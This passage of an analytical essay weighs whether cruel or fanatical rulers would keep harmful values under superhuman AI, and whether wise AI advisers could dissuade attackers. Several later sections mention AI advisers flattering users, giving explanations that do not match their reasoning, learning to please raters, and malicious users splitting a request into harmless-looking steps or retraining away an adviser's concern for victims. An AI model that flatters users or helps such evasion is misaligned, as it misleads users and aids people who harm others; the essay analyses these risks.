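The commenter Thane Ruthenis objected that many people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that admiration isn't enough for them because terrorising someone gives a different thrill. Others, Ruthenis said, like having a group that everyone is allowed to mistreat, and might deliberately include one in their ideal world. Ruthenis wasn't sure that these preferences would survive reflection, but thought the danger was great enough to make human extinction better than Putin controlling an AI of this kind.

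Another commenter suggested that a bully wants enjoyment and dominates people only to get it. We can test this by asking whether he would keep bullying if he stopped enjoying it. Most people would stop watching films that bored them, but parents look after a sick child however unpleasant it is. If bullying is more like watching films, an AI could give the bully the same enjoyment without a victim.

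Habryka wasn't convinced, even though this would have helped his case. He thought the same reasoning would turn every desire into a desire for pleasant feelings. Chester's experiments also give some reason for doubt. People with high sadism scores enjoyed their aggression less when they thought it had done no harm, so a sadist might be dissatisfied with a victim he knew was a puppet.

Habryka preferred to argue about scale, saying that a dictator who enjoyed terrorizing people might keep a small circle of victims and leave the rest of the universe alone. Ruthenis replied that a selfish dictator might not bother to fill the rest of the universe with anyone, in which case the victims would be a large share of everyone alive. Habryka answered that nearly everybody wants children, and wants their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the universe.

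But as one commenter noticed, Habryka seems to apply different standards to good and evil. He thinks a dictator would create people who really suffer only if he cared about their inner lives in great detail, and would otherwise settle for convincing imitations. By the same reasoning, the dictator would create people who are really happy only if he cared about their inner lives just as much, yet Habryka expects most rulers to create such people. Another commenter thought that people who love cruelty might explore it as artists explore art, and want the people they love to enjoy it too. Habryka agreed that someone with an active preference for torture would be a much harder case, and relied instead on such people being rare.

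He may be right about that, but the evidence is poor. Habryka distrusts the research on psychopathy because he thinks the researchers want to find people who are categorically evil. He also points out that most psychological traits vary by degree, and doubts that anyone is indifferent to the suffering of everyone else. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, replied that the scale could run from compassion through indifference to pleasure in other people's pain. Variation by degree doesn't rule out people at the far end of that scale.

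### Hatred that outlives its reasons

Habryka assumed that a ruler would need an unusual theory of personal identity to think that torturing copies of Bob would hurt Bob. A commenter found this much too intellectual, arguing that someone obsessed with Bob can't think about him without wanting to hurt him more. Once Bob is in as much pain as possible, making another Bob is the only thing left that feels like hurting him more. Each copy briefly relieves the anger but doesn't remove it, so there is no natural place to stop.

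This sounded to Habryka like a compulsion that most people would be glad to lose on reflection. The commenter agreed that some would, and that something like therapy could help them. But another person might regard his hatred as part of who he is. He would see that Bob would suffer less if he let it go, so he would be careful to reflect only in ways that kept the hatred intact.

Ruthenis made a similar point about religion. A believer might start out wanting sinners in hell because God wants them there. After enough years, he might come to see a just world as one in which bad people burn, and he could keep that view after losing his faith. The boy who still hates his neighbours after learning that the school fire was an accident is in the same position. A preference could plausibly survive in these ways after the belief behind it is corrected, but nobody in the dispute offered evidence of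 how often this happens.

### Locking in values

Value lock-in means fixing one's present values so that no later argument or experience can change them. A person could do this before thinking about whether those values are any good. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Habryka, asked whether Putin would fail to reflect on anything important even with a superhuman AI at his disposal. Stein-Perlman had no strong view, but suggested this might happen because people don't like changing their minds, and Putin might ignore an AI that told him something strange or implied that he was a bad person.

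Habryka found this hard to imagine, because Putin understands the value of intelligence and information, and with an AI to keep him alive he would have centuries to improve himself. Staying the same for that long would take effort. But another commenter observed that he could become far cleverer and better informed without ever questioning his values. If he wants Russia to dominate its neighbours, he might even have a reason to lock his values in, since he should expect less of that domination if he later stops wanting it.

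In the May discussion, one participant called lock-in a very strange thing to choose. Another thought religious people might choose it to protect their faith, and admitted to wanting a weaker safeguard of the same sort. If their future self ever filled the universe with torture chambers, this participant would want their present self to come back and find out what had gone wrong. They worried about a single bad change, which frequent checks would catch, and about slow drift, in which each of a million small changes looks reasonable but the person ends up a psychopath and is pleased with the result.

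These are good reasons for a decent person to limit how their values can change, but a dictator could use the same reasons to protect his cruelty. Habryka doesn't claim this would never happen. He was imagining a Putin whose AI serves him well and makes no stupid mistakes, and he accepts that in most worlds where Putin gains great power, things would go much less sensibly.

### The order in which people learn things

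Even someone willing to reflect might reach different conclusions depending on where he starts. One participant in the May discussion argued that the same person could settle into either of two stable sets of preferences, and gave beer as an example. Most people dislike their first beer. Some keep drinking it until they like it and are glad they did, while those who stop don't miss it.

The participant then applied it to Hitler. Suppose he learns every fact about the Jews and sees that his reasons for hating them were false. By then he may have come to enjoy feeling superior, and he may keep the hatred because he likes how it feels. If he had learned the facts as a young man, he might never have come to enjoy that feeling.

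Another participant replied that tastes rest on beliefs we haven't noticed. We stop wanting to go to a restaurant when we learn that it's closed, and a favourite dish stops tasting good after it gives us food poisoning. This participant had once found a prescribed opioid so pleasant that they thought about it for a month, but when they took it again later they didn't enjoy it, apparently because some part of them had learned that it wasn't good for them. Whether Hitler is superior to anyone is also a question of fact. If he faced it honestly, the pleasure might disappear, and then the order in which he had learned things wouldn't matter.

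This is a good reply about the pleasure of feeling superior, which does seem to include a belief, but it is less convincing as a general account of taste. People who know that a virus made them ill are often still disgusted by the last thing they ate beforehand, so the disgust doesn't depend on a mistaken belief about the food. The reply also fails for a sadist who correctly believes that his victim is in pain.

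### Fanatics who don't want to know more

David Althaus, who writes about how human malice could affect the long-term future, had raised a different problem before Habryka's post. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he named malevolence (traits such as sadism, psychopathy and spite) and ideological fanaticism as the two human failings that worried him most. Both can lead someone to value suffering for its own sake, and both can resist change. But some malevolent people dislike their urges and would remove them if they could, while others think empathy is weakness, and fanatics belong to movements that treat doubt as evil.

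Althaus and colleagues developed the second half of this argument in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026). They define fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. The most dangerous people have all three. A Nazi who held his beliefs with ordinary uncertainty, for example, could still change his mind.

Preference idealisation rests on the idea that people should want different things if they learn they were wrong. Althaus and colleagues think many fanatics reject this. Someone who believes a holy book contains God's final word doesn't think further study could improve on it. Yudkowsky's version also depends on what people would want if they were more like the people they wished they were. A fanatic may wish he were more devout and less inclined to doubt, and idealising him by his own standards would then make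 him worse.

Althaus and colleagues give the example of the leader of a theocratic state who gets control of a superhuman AI in 2040, after having thousands of people tortured and executed. If he learned the truth, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies had been largely right. Nothing in his life suggests he would want to know this. They suspect that an AI devoted to his wishes would spare him the pain and change the world to match his beliefs.

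Yudkowsky had once suggested that terrorists wise enough to build a superhuman AI that did what they wanted might also be humble enough to question their own commandments. Althaus and colleagues reply that fanatics could steal the technology from someone else. The Soviet Union got nuclear weapons without becoming any more open to doubt. But they think a fanatic who is certain that he is right should expect more knowledge to prove it, so he might agree to a fair process of learning if someone presented it to him that way.

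Habryka thinks this picture of fanatics is a caricature. In his experience, people are fundamentalists mostly because the people around them are, and nearly all of them soften or leave when their company changes. That fits what happened to Augustine and to some former members of Aum. But dictators may not change this way, because an all-powerful ruler can choose who surrounds him.

He also objects to how many fanatics Althaus and colleagues count. Using support for ideological violence as a rough measure, they estimate that there are between 500 million and 1 billion, or 6% to 12% of humanity. The total includes about 100 million African Christians who think that violence against civilians in defence of Christianity can be justified, and about 150 million Muslims who think the same of suicide bombing in defence of Islam. Habryka points out that this standard is much looser than the definition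 of fanatics as people with no doubts at all. He is right that a person can approve of violence in a survey and still be open to argument. Althaus and colleagues themselves say that many fanatics can reform, so their figure shouldn't be read as a count of people who could never change.

Habryka wondered whether a simple survey could show if people want to go on believing things that are false. Some evidence already exists. Althaus and colleagues cite a study in which about a fifth of people in Western countries leaned against basing their beliefs on evidence, and a survey in which 30% of Americans said they would side with their religion if science contradicted it. More than 90% of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right in such conflicts. But people who say this presumably think their religion is true, so their answers don't show that they would keep it if they knew it was false.

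### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

Althaus and colleagues also listed the ten deadliest cases of intentional mass killing since 1800 and judged that fanaticism was a major driver of eight, including the Holocaust, Stalin's and Mao's killings, and the Taiping Rebellion, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought a holy war in China. The two exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, where the main motive was greed. The ten account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in all the atrocities they found that killed more than 100,000 people.

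The count depends on several judgement calls, most of which they set out themselves:

- They left out famines that nobody intended, such as the one that killed about 30 million people during Mao's Great Leap Forward. They included the famine of the 1930s in Ukraine, because they think Stalin made it worse on purpose.
- They split the Second World War into three entries. Treating it as one would change the list, though not the finding that fanaticism contributed to most of the deaths.
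- For three cases from before the First World War, the totals include deaths from disease and hunger, because the records don't separate them from killings.
- If they had adjusted for the size of the world's population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the list and reduced the eight to seven.
- Starting in 1800 excludes most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people.

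Calling fanaticism a major driver is also a judgement. Althaus and colleagues mean that it was one of a handful of most important causes, alongside others such as economic collapse and the struggle for power. One critic argued that ideology has little influence and that just as many people would be killed without it, citing the Mongol conquests as slaughter that needed no ideology. That seems true of some wars, but not of the Holocaust or Stalin's purges, which did little to increase the power of the states that carried them out.

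The history counts against Habryka's view that fanatical dedication is hard to combine with holding power. Althaus and colleagues show that Hitler, Lenin and Mao were all committed to their ideologies years before they took power, so the need to stay in power does not explain why they adopted them. Such leaders could think quite clearly about armies and rivals while remaining dogmatic about everything else.

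The list is very weak evidence about whether malicious preferences are intrinsic, though, because it shows what rulers did with the beliefs they had, and many of those beliefs were false. A Nazi who accepted that the Jews weren't plotting against Germany might have lost his reason for wanting them dead. The more of the past killing fanaticism explains, the more of it may have depended on errors, but that helps only if fanatics will accept correction.

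### A survey about creating hell

Althaus and colleagues wanted to know how many people would choose endless punishment if they could. They surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed only 1,084, after removing people who failed either of two attention checks, didn't say they had answered honestly, gave no valid age, or gave answers that couldn't add up, such as that 70% of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60% deserves unbearable pain for ever.

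In the main question, the researchers asked participants whether they agreed that, if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". In two others, they asked whether the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and whether the participant would create one. Since people often agree with statements without thinking, the researchers counted only those who also chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it.

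| Agreed, and gave matching answers | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Without the requirement for matching answers, 18–20% of respondents in the United States and Britain agreed with the question about hell, compared with 51–57% in the other four countries. The gap suggests that many people agreed without meaning it. In Pakistan, 51% agreed, but only about 11% also gave both matching answers, and 13% of the original Pakistani sample had passed the checks.

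Althaus and colleagues warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable. Some participants may have read quickly and answered only to show that they disapprove of evil people. The samples came from online panels that don't represent their countries, and the translations may have changed the meaning. Results were similar but somewhat less punitive among 748 participants selected by stricter criteria. The researchers hope few people would act on their answers, but add that a powerful enough AI could make acting as easy as answering a survey.

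People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on a questionnaire about sadism, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlations with questions about fanaticism were a little stronger, at 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was for the view that society should always enforce the participant's own principles, even if others disagree. A correlation of 0.25 is modest, so most of the variation in support for hell has little to do with sadism. Many of these people probably think that justice requires endless pain, which is a moral belief that an argument might change.

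That belief doesn't seem to need a religious basis. Most people in China are atheist or agnostic, yet China's results were among the higher ones. This gives some support to Ruthenis's idea that a wish for hell could outlast faith in God. Althaus and colleagues also quote the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who opens a book with his own detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler but insists that he would never want to act on it, because of what he has learned about how brains produce behaviour. His case shows that someone can feel the wish strongly and reject it on reflection. The survey doesn't show how many participants would do the same, since it measured what they wanted when they answered.

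### Facts, values and what counts as reflection

Much of this dispute is about facts. Researchers could in principle find out how many powerful people enjoy cruelty, whether secure rulers become kinder, and how often hatred fades once the reasons for it are gone. Habryka and his critics mostly exchanged guesses and anecdotes on these questions, and better evidence could narrow their disagreement.

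It wouldn't settle every disagreement, because some are about values. One commenter would rather have no future at all than a new paradise in which a single person suffers torture for as long as physics allows. Habryka thinks enough happiness could outweigh that torture. The two could agree on every fact about Putin and still disagree about whether to fear him more than extinction.

They also disagree about what reflection involves. Another commenter complained that nobody has defined CEV precisely, and different procedures could give very different results for the same person. If reflection includes only the changes a person would choose for himself, the theocrat in 2040 would choose to become more devout, and Althaus and colleagues are right to fear him. Habryka's optimism is more reasonable if the theocrat has to learn all the relevant facts before he can make any of his values permanent,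 because he can then no longer protect his faith from the evidence. Even so, Bob's tormentor might still keep his hatred.

Habryka's conclusion is therefore most plausible for a kind of reflection that a fanatic would probably refuse. Someone would have to persuade him to begin it or make it a condition of giving him power, and he wouldn't have to accept that condition if he already controlled the AI.

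## The proposal for wise AI advisers

A theocrat who already commands a superhuman AI can have it confirm whatever he believes. Some people who work on AI safety hope that good advice can reach careless or dangerous people well before anyone commands such a system. A wise AI adviser is an AI system built to improve people's judgement while leaving the decisions to them. Its supporters mostly want it to help humanity handle the arrival of very powerful AI, but some also make claims about how it would affect people with bad intentions.

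### Leong's wisdom explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, a prize-winning entry in a 2024 essay competition, Chris Leong suggests that AI companies should aim for a "wisdom explosion" instead. He deliberately leaves wisdom loosely defined. He imagines people and AI systems making each other wiser, within one organisation or across several that work together. Each gain should make the next easier, because wise people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question.

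Leong thinks an intelligence explosion would probably end in catastrophe. Powerful AI would spread through open-source projects, published research and espionage. Attackers would then have the advantage, since they need to get lucky only once and defenders have to succeed every time. Reckless people would also gain by racing ahead while careful people were still working out what to do. Leong expects wisdom technology to be safer, partly because of four claims about bad actors:

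- Malicious and reckless people are less likely to pursue it, because they care less about wisdom than about raw capability.
- Reckless people would find it harder to build, because the people involved need some wisdom to get the process started.
- If reckless people got hold of it anyway, using it might show them their own foolishness. They might then delete it, hand it to someone more responsible or become more responsible themselves.
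- Responsible people could use it to persuade irresponsible ones without manipulating them.

Only the first claim mentions malicious people. Someone who races to build a dangerous AI usually doesn't want anybody to die, so learning how likely a disaster is would give him a reason to slow down. But Martin wants the neighbouring town destroyed, and if he is patient and careful, he has no foolishness of this kind to discover.

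The first claim, if true, also makes persuasion harder. Malicious people who don't want a wise AI are less likely to misuse it, but they are also less likely to hear its advice. The fourth claim partly avoids this problem, because a responsible person could use the AI to work out what to say to Martin and then say it in person, though Martin would still have to listen.

Leong has since worried that most work on wisdom might speed up AI development in general. The idea that attack has the advantage also appears in a comment on *Selected graphics showing progress towards AGI*. The comment, which previews an essay about surviving advanced AI, lists three challenges: speed, uncertainty, and vulnerability to catastrophic threats that are hard or costly to defend against. If one successful attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, persuasion has to work on nearly every potential attacker.

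### Machine wisdom as metacognition

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), give a more precise account of what a wise machine would do. They think wisdom is for problems that calculation can't solve, for example because two values conflict or nobody can say how likely the outcomes are. People handle many such problems with rules of thumb, but even good rules often conflict, as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do.

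A wise person therefore also needs metacognition, which means monitoring and managing one's own thinking. On this account, metacognition involves finding missing information, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether the result makes sense. One example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because she realises he knows more about a patient's history.

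An adviser with these skills could help the militia leader without telling him what to value. It could ask how he knows that the people across the river are about to attack, and who else might know. It could point out that striking first and avoiding a needless war are both sensible rules, and ask which fits his situation. It could also ask what would happen to his own people if he attacked and turned out to be wrong.

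Johnson and colleagues thought in early 2026 that AI systems were still weak at this kind of thinking, since they often invented an answer instead of admitting ignorance. The researchers propose training AI to reason wisely instead of trying to give it the "right" values, because people disagree about what those are. In *Summary*, a 2024 forum post about an earlier version of the article, Leong compares his wisdom explosion to the article's idea that the benefits of wise AI would reinforce each other. For example, if an AI explains its reasoning clearly, people can correct it more easily and have more reason to cooperate with it.

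Good metacognition doesn't guarantee good aims. Johnson and colleagues note that most models of wisdom also include concern for others, and suggest that this concern might benefit even selfish people, because they often deal with the same partners repeatedly or need a good reputation. But a dictator whom nobody can punish, or a bomber who expects to die, has little need for regular partners or a good reputation. Smith's reply to the all-powerful Caligula had much the same weakness.

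### Shared advice between rivals

Ben Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* focuses more on helping people coordinate. He imagines that people trust their AI advisers, who deserve this trust because they use reliable methods, and that the advisers share enough common ground for people to rely on one another's too. If an intelligence explosion were dangerous, the advisers would warn everyone, and people could act together because each would know that the others had heard the same warning. Goldhaber thinks this could also help governments tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects out of fear.

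An invented example shows why shared advice might work on frightened rivals. Suppose the militia leader values the possible outcomes like this:

| | The other side stays peaceful | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| He stays peaceful | 4 | 0 |
| He attacks | 3 | 2 |

He would prefer peace, but the worst outcome for him is to stay peaceful while the other side attacks. If he thinks the other side will stay peaceful with probability *p*, then peace is worth 4*p* to him on average, and attacking is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Peace is the better choice if *p* is greater than two thirds. An adviser that both sides trusted might truthfully raise his estimate from 50% to 80%, and do the same for the other leader. Neither would then attack, although their preferences would not have changed.

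Now suppose that he also enjoys his neighbours' suffering, so that attacking is worth two points more to him whatever they do. Attacking is then worth *p* + 4, which is greater than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. He would attack even if the adviser convinced him that his neighbours were certain to stay peaceful.

In a later post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber worries that some groups will listen to cautious AI systems while others race ahead. That could "turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma". In a stag hunt, as in the table, each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, so reassurance isn't enough. Goldhaber hopes that shared institutions, such as new scientific bodies or structured debates, could prevent this split. Someone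 who wants his rivals to suffer would need a different kind of incentive, such as a high chance that his attack would fail.

### Five conditions for persuasion

For advice to stop an attack, the person planning it has to consult the adviser, trust it, have an aim that depends on a false belief, change that belief, and act on the change. Even if 70% of people got past each stage, only about 17% would get past all five. The 70% is invented, and the true figures would differ between stages and between people. Which stage is hardest depends on where the harmful aim comes from:

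| Source of the aim | Where persuasion is most likely to fail |
|---|---|
| Fear based on a factual error | He doesn't trust reassuring news about an enemy |
| A moral mistake, such as thinking heretics deserve to die | He doesn't change his belief, because no plain fact refutes it |
| Hatred that has outlived its original reason | His aim no longer depends on a false belief |
| Sadism | His aim never depended on a false belief |
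| Greed, as with the heir | His belief that he will profit is true |
| Fanaticism | He doesn't consult or trust anyone outside his movement |
| Fear of a leader, as in Aum | He changes his belief but doesn't dare to act on it |
| Recklessness | He accepts the danger but keeps going because his rivals do |

The first stage may be getting easier. Goldhaber thinks AI advisers already shape decisions across society, so someone who becomes interested in violence may well be talking to one already. But asking for advice about exams is very different from asking whether to kill someone. An attacker may also want help with methods, as Bartkus allegedly did, without wanting an AI's opinion of his aims.

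Trust may be harder to get. The militia leader has little reason to believe an adviser from a country he thinks is arming his neighbours. Goldhaber warns that people would stop trusting an adviser if its developers had decided in advance what it should recommend. An adviser designed to talk people out of violence seems to have this problem, because everyone knows what it will conclude. It could still be honest about the facts, including unwelcome ones. If the neighbours really are buying weapons, admitting this might make the leader more willing to believe the adviser when it says they aren't planning a raid.

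Costello and colleagues showed that dialogue with an AI can get many ordinary believers past the fourth stage, at least about conspiracy theories. Fanatics may refuse the kind of reflection that would change their minds. Neither finding helps with people who have no relevant false belief, however much they trust the adviser.

Advice is more likely to work on reckless people than on malicious ones. The head of a company racing to build a powerful AI presumably wants to avoid a catastrophe, so advice only has to improve his estimate of the risk. If he already accepts the risk and keeps going because he expects his rivals to, he needs an agreement with them, which Goldhaber's shared advisers might help him reach. But some people are reckless because they are callous. A man who expects to profit while strangers suffer the accident may have judged the risk correctly, and better information wouldn't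 give him a selfish reason to stop.

### Making a malicious user more effective

The competition that Leong entered defined wisdom as thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors, which an attacker would also like to avoid. Johnson and colleagues also give the example of Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost the election and asks what could have caused it. Someone planning a massacre could do the same and fix the weaknesses he found. Aum had many difficulties with its weapons, and an adviser that helped its leaders notice their mistakes could have made the group much more dangerous.

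One reply is Leong's first claim, that malicious people are less likely to want wisdom. That may be true of wisdom about how to live, but if wise AI is also good at ordinary planning, malicious people will want it for the same reasons as everyone else. They might also be able to get it. Leong expects powerful AI to spread through open-source projects and espionage, and wisdom technology could spread the same way.

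A second reply is that a truly wise adviser would care about the victims and refuse to help. This safeguard works only if the adviser's concern for others is hard to remove, since someone with his own copy could try to train the adviser to reason just as carefully about how to kill. A malicious user could also hide his purpose and ask for help with one harmless-looking step at a time.

Developers could reduce the danger by having the adviser talk freely about a person's aims but refuse to help with weapons or targets. For example, it could discuss Bartkus's views about consent with him but not help him with explosives. General help with planning is harder to withhold, because nearly every peaceful user wants it.

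### Advice that nobody can check

*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, another entry in the same competition, objects to the whole idea of building wise machines. The argument is roughly this:

1. Wisdom is the ability to form good views by intuition, without careful reasoning.
2. People can easily report an intuition but often can't justify it, so others have to take it on faith.
3. Early powerful AI systems may not have good aims, so people need to be able to check the reasons for what they recommend.
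4. We should therefore build AI that reasons carefully and openly, and keep relying on our own moral intuitions for now.

The post compares wisdom to the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network picks out promising moves almost instantly but can't explain its choices, and a separate search explores where those moves might lead. For moral advice, the post favours an AI like the philosopher Peter Singer, who works out the implications of widely shared intuitions step by step, over one like the Dalai Lama, whose insights might be good but would be hard to verify.

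Leong commented that his position was "the exact opposite". The disagreement is partly over the meaning of "wisdom", which the first step defines as something close to intuition. The skills Johnson and colleagues describe, such as seeking other perspectives and noticing the limits of one's knowledge, can produce reasons that others can inspect. But the warning about faith still applies to any adviser whose advice is better than its explanations.

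It applies especially to persuasion, because an argument the listener can't check is manipulative. Suppose an AI tells Martin to spare the town because it senses that he would regret the attack. He can only decide whether to trust it. If it instead shows him how to tell that the letter about the raid is forged, he can check for himself.

Johnson and colleagues add that AI systems often give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. This matters less when the evidence can be judged on its own, since a proof of forgery is equally good whatever process produced it. But if Martin has to rely on the AI to tell him which facts are relevant, the mismatch is a bigger problem, because a selection of true facts can still mislead him.

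Moral advice is the hardest to check. If developers train an AI on experts' ratings of its arguments, they may teach it to please the experts rather than to be right. Johnson and colleagues raise this concern about training in general, noting that human judges may like an answer for the wrong reasons. They propose testing wisdom by giving an AI realistic dilemmas with plenty of context and judging its reasoning as well as its conclusion. That would be an improvement, but someone still has to decide what counts as good reasoning.

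In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong favours training AI to imitate people whom the developers consider wise. The result depends heavily on who the developers are. Aum's leaders would presumably have chosen Asahara, and their adviser might have argued that killing the movement's opponents was good for the people killed.

A persuasive adviser that is wrong could therefore do harm even if its makers mean well. If millions of people rely on the same one, they may all make the same mistake, so the shared reasoning that Goldhaber wants for coordination also carries a risk. Forethought, a research organisation, warns that early, imperfect tools could become hard to replace because people already trust them. People could reduce these risks by consulting several independently built advisers and treating agreement among them as evidence, though advisers trained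 on similar material may share errors. It also seems sensible to trust advisers more on factual questions, such as whether a raid is coming, than on moral ones, such as who deserves to die.

### Advisers that flatter their users

People can also choose an adviser that agrees with them. Goldhaber admits that AI advisers might entrench what each user already believes, and that the average user might prefer flattery even if developers knew how to prevent it. He also expects many groups to advertise their AI as truthful whether or not it is, which would make it hard for even a well-meaning person to choose among them.

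Forethought describes a more extreme version, in which some people get nearly all their information through their own AI systems and rarely encounter an outside view. It compares this to cults that move members into communal housing and cut them off from relatives who ask questions. Aum's most committed members lived in a similar way, and a flattering AI could produce some of the same isolation without anyone leaving home. Bad information also makes it harder to recognise better information. A man who has spent a year with an adviser that confirms his suspicions may treat any disagreement as further evidence of the plot he suspects.

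Forethought hopes AI could also help people reflect on their values, or warn them in real time when they are about to do something they might regret. But it expects only some users to switch on such warnings, and someone looking forward to revenge is unlikely to be one of them. If the warnings were on by default in every popular assistant, he might see one before he thought of turning them off.

Goldhaber prefers to address flattery by giving AI advisers a fiduciary duty, an obligation to serve the user's real interests even when the user wants something else. He gives the example of a doctor, who looks after a patient's health and doesn't simply do what the patient asks. Doctors also have duties to public health that can override what they owe to a particular patient. An AI adviser would need similar duties to other people, particularly if the user wants to hurt someone. Developers may also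 bias an adviser for their own benefit, for instance by training it not to express concern about AI development, so a fiduciary duty would have to restrain them too.

### When users say they want to hurt someone

AI companies already have to decide what to do about users who seem violent. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes OpenAI's approach. When OpenAI's systems detect that a user may be planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers think there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may tell the police. ChatGPT directs users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and OpenAI wrote that it wasn't reporting self-harm cases to the police, to protect people's privacy. Someone like Bartkus, who was suicidal and planning an attack, could fall under both policies.

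A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 showed how hard it is to judge threats. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June because of violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided the case didn't meet the company's threshold. After the shooting, OpenAI said it would refer such cases to the police more readily. The ban didn't prevent the attack, but one case can't show how often bans or referrals prevent violence. Successful referrals are also hard to count, because when no attack follows, nobody can be sure the user would have carried one out.

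Refusing to explain how to build a bomb may leave the user less able to attack, and the police may be able to stop him, but neither is likely to change what he wants. Crisis support might change it, particularly if despair is much of the reason for his plan. The wise adviser would try to find out why the user wants to hurt people and whether he is mistaken, so none of these measures tests it.

A company could combine the two by refusing to help with the attack but continuing the conversation. It probably couldn't promise secrecy, since keeping quiet about an imminent attack would be hard to justify to the victims. But people with violent plans have a reason to avoid or lie to an adviser that they know may report them, so the reports that protect victims could also drive away some of the people an honest adviser might have persuaded. Therapists face a similar problem with dangerous patients.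 Unlike most patients, an AI user can switch in seconds to an adviser that asks no questions.

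## Defence when a few attackers are enough

An honest adviser could talk most would-be attackers out of their plans and still fail to prevent a catastrophe, because the few who weren't persuaded might be enough to cause one. How much harm those few can do depends on the weapons they can get. A man with a knife can rarely kill more than a handful of people before someone stops him, but a man with a nuclear bomb could kill most of a city.

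### Bostrom's easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and partly because these are so hard to produce, only nine states have nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's alternative history, anyone can make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

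Szilard couldn't have kept this secret for long. Other physicists would have had the same idea, and he couldn't have explained why they should keep quiet without revealing the idea. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would already have hidden what they needed. Bostrom thinks attackers would have destroyed many cities, and he calls this the optimistic scenario.

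Bostrom uses "apocalyptic residual" to mean people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this and that no punishment would deter them. That figure is a guess, and the laboratory studies of spite are far too small to check it.

The motives Bostrom lists include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and wanting to see what would happen. Correcting a false belief might stop someone who is deluded, but not an extortionist who is right that a threatened city would pay.

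A destructive enough weapon could threaten civilisation even if it weren't that easy to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could instead release a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He mentions Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda as groups that would likely have used such weapons if they had obtained them.

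Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless at least one of three present conditions changes. The conditions are that states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide variety of motives. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

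### Building defences first

The attack–defence balance is how hard it is to do a certain kind of harm compared with how hard it is to prevent it. A technology is asymmetric if a few attackers can use it to do harm that is far harder to prevent than to cause. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be an extreme example.

Leong's point that attackers need to get lucky only once doesn't apply to every attack. An attacker who has to get past two independent barriers needs to get lucky twice. If each barrier stops nine attempts out of ten, only one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

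People can also shift the balance by choosing what to invent first. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that, for example, a way of detecting new diseases arrives before an easy way of making them. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed something similar in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration.

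Buterin describes how this might work against a pandemic in a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025). In his imagined 2042, scientists sequence a new virus, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine take some weeks, but filters already clean the air in most buildings. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Together with the filters, this brings the average number of people each patient infects below one, so the outbreak disappears within two months.

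This kind of defence can work even though two people in five ignore the advice, so it can tolerate far more failures than persuading attackers can. The people who need to wear masks also have a reason to cooperate, since they don't want to get ill.

In *d/acc*, Buterin argues for defences that don't depend on a central authority and would keep people safe whoever was in charge. When attacking is easy, people look for a protector, who may end up ruling them permanently. A central authority can also be the source of the danger. He suggests, for instance, that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic. He doesn't think slowing all technology down would work for long, because anyone who secretly carried on would get ahead.

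The objection he takes most seriously is that there may not be time. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, people can't wait for every building to install air filters. In reply, he suggests making people legally liable for harm done with AI. Liability could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses in a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would support the ability to shut down 90–99% of the world's computing power for a year or two. Large AI chips could, for example, stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. He hopes this would buy time to prepare, though it would also concentrate a lot of power in those bodies.

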